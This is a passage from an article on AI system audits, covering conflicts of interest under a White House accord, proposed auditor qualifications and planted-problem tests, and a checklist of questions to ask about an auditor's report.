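The White House accord has the same gap, as Desai pointed out in November. In one of Desai's examples, a firm helps to design a company's safety controls, agrees to a narrow audit of them and then issues a favourable report. Customers could easily mistake the report for approval of the whole system, and the accord does not rule out this arrangement.

Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, publish their methods, disclose conflicts of interest and undergo independent quality reviews. Such rules could favour accredited audit firms like Desai's own, but Desai concedes that neither technical evaluators nor traditional auditors are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Governments may adopt existing accreditation because it is available, and leave management-system auditors to judge dangerous capabilities. Requiring auditors to pass a planted-problem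 test in the relevant field would prevent that.

### Questions to ask about an auditor's report

Until such tests are common, anyone who has to rely on an audit can ask:

- Which version of the model did the auditors test, and is it the version in use?
- What result would have counted as a failure, and did they decide this before they saw the results?
- How many attempts did they make, and how rare a failure could they have missed?
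- Who did the specialist work, and what problems have those people found before?
- Has this team found planted problems of this kind, and how often did it flag clean models by mistake?
- Did anyone else inspect the records or repeat part of the work, and where did they disagree?
- Who chose and paid the auditors, and could the developer change the report?
- What did the auditors leave out or ask for and not get?
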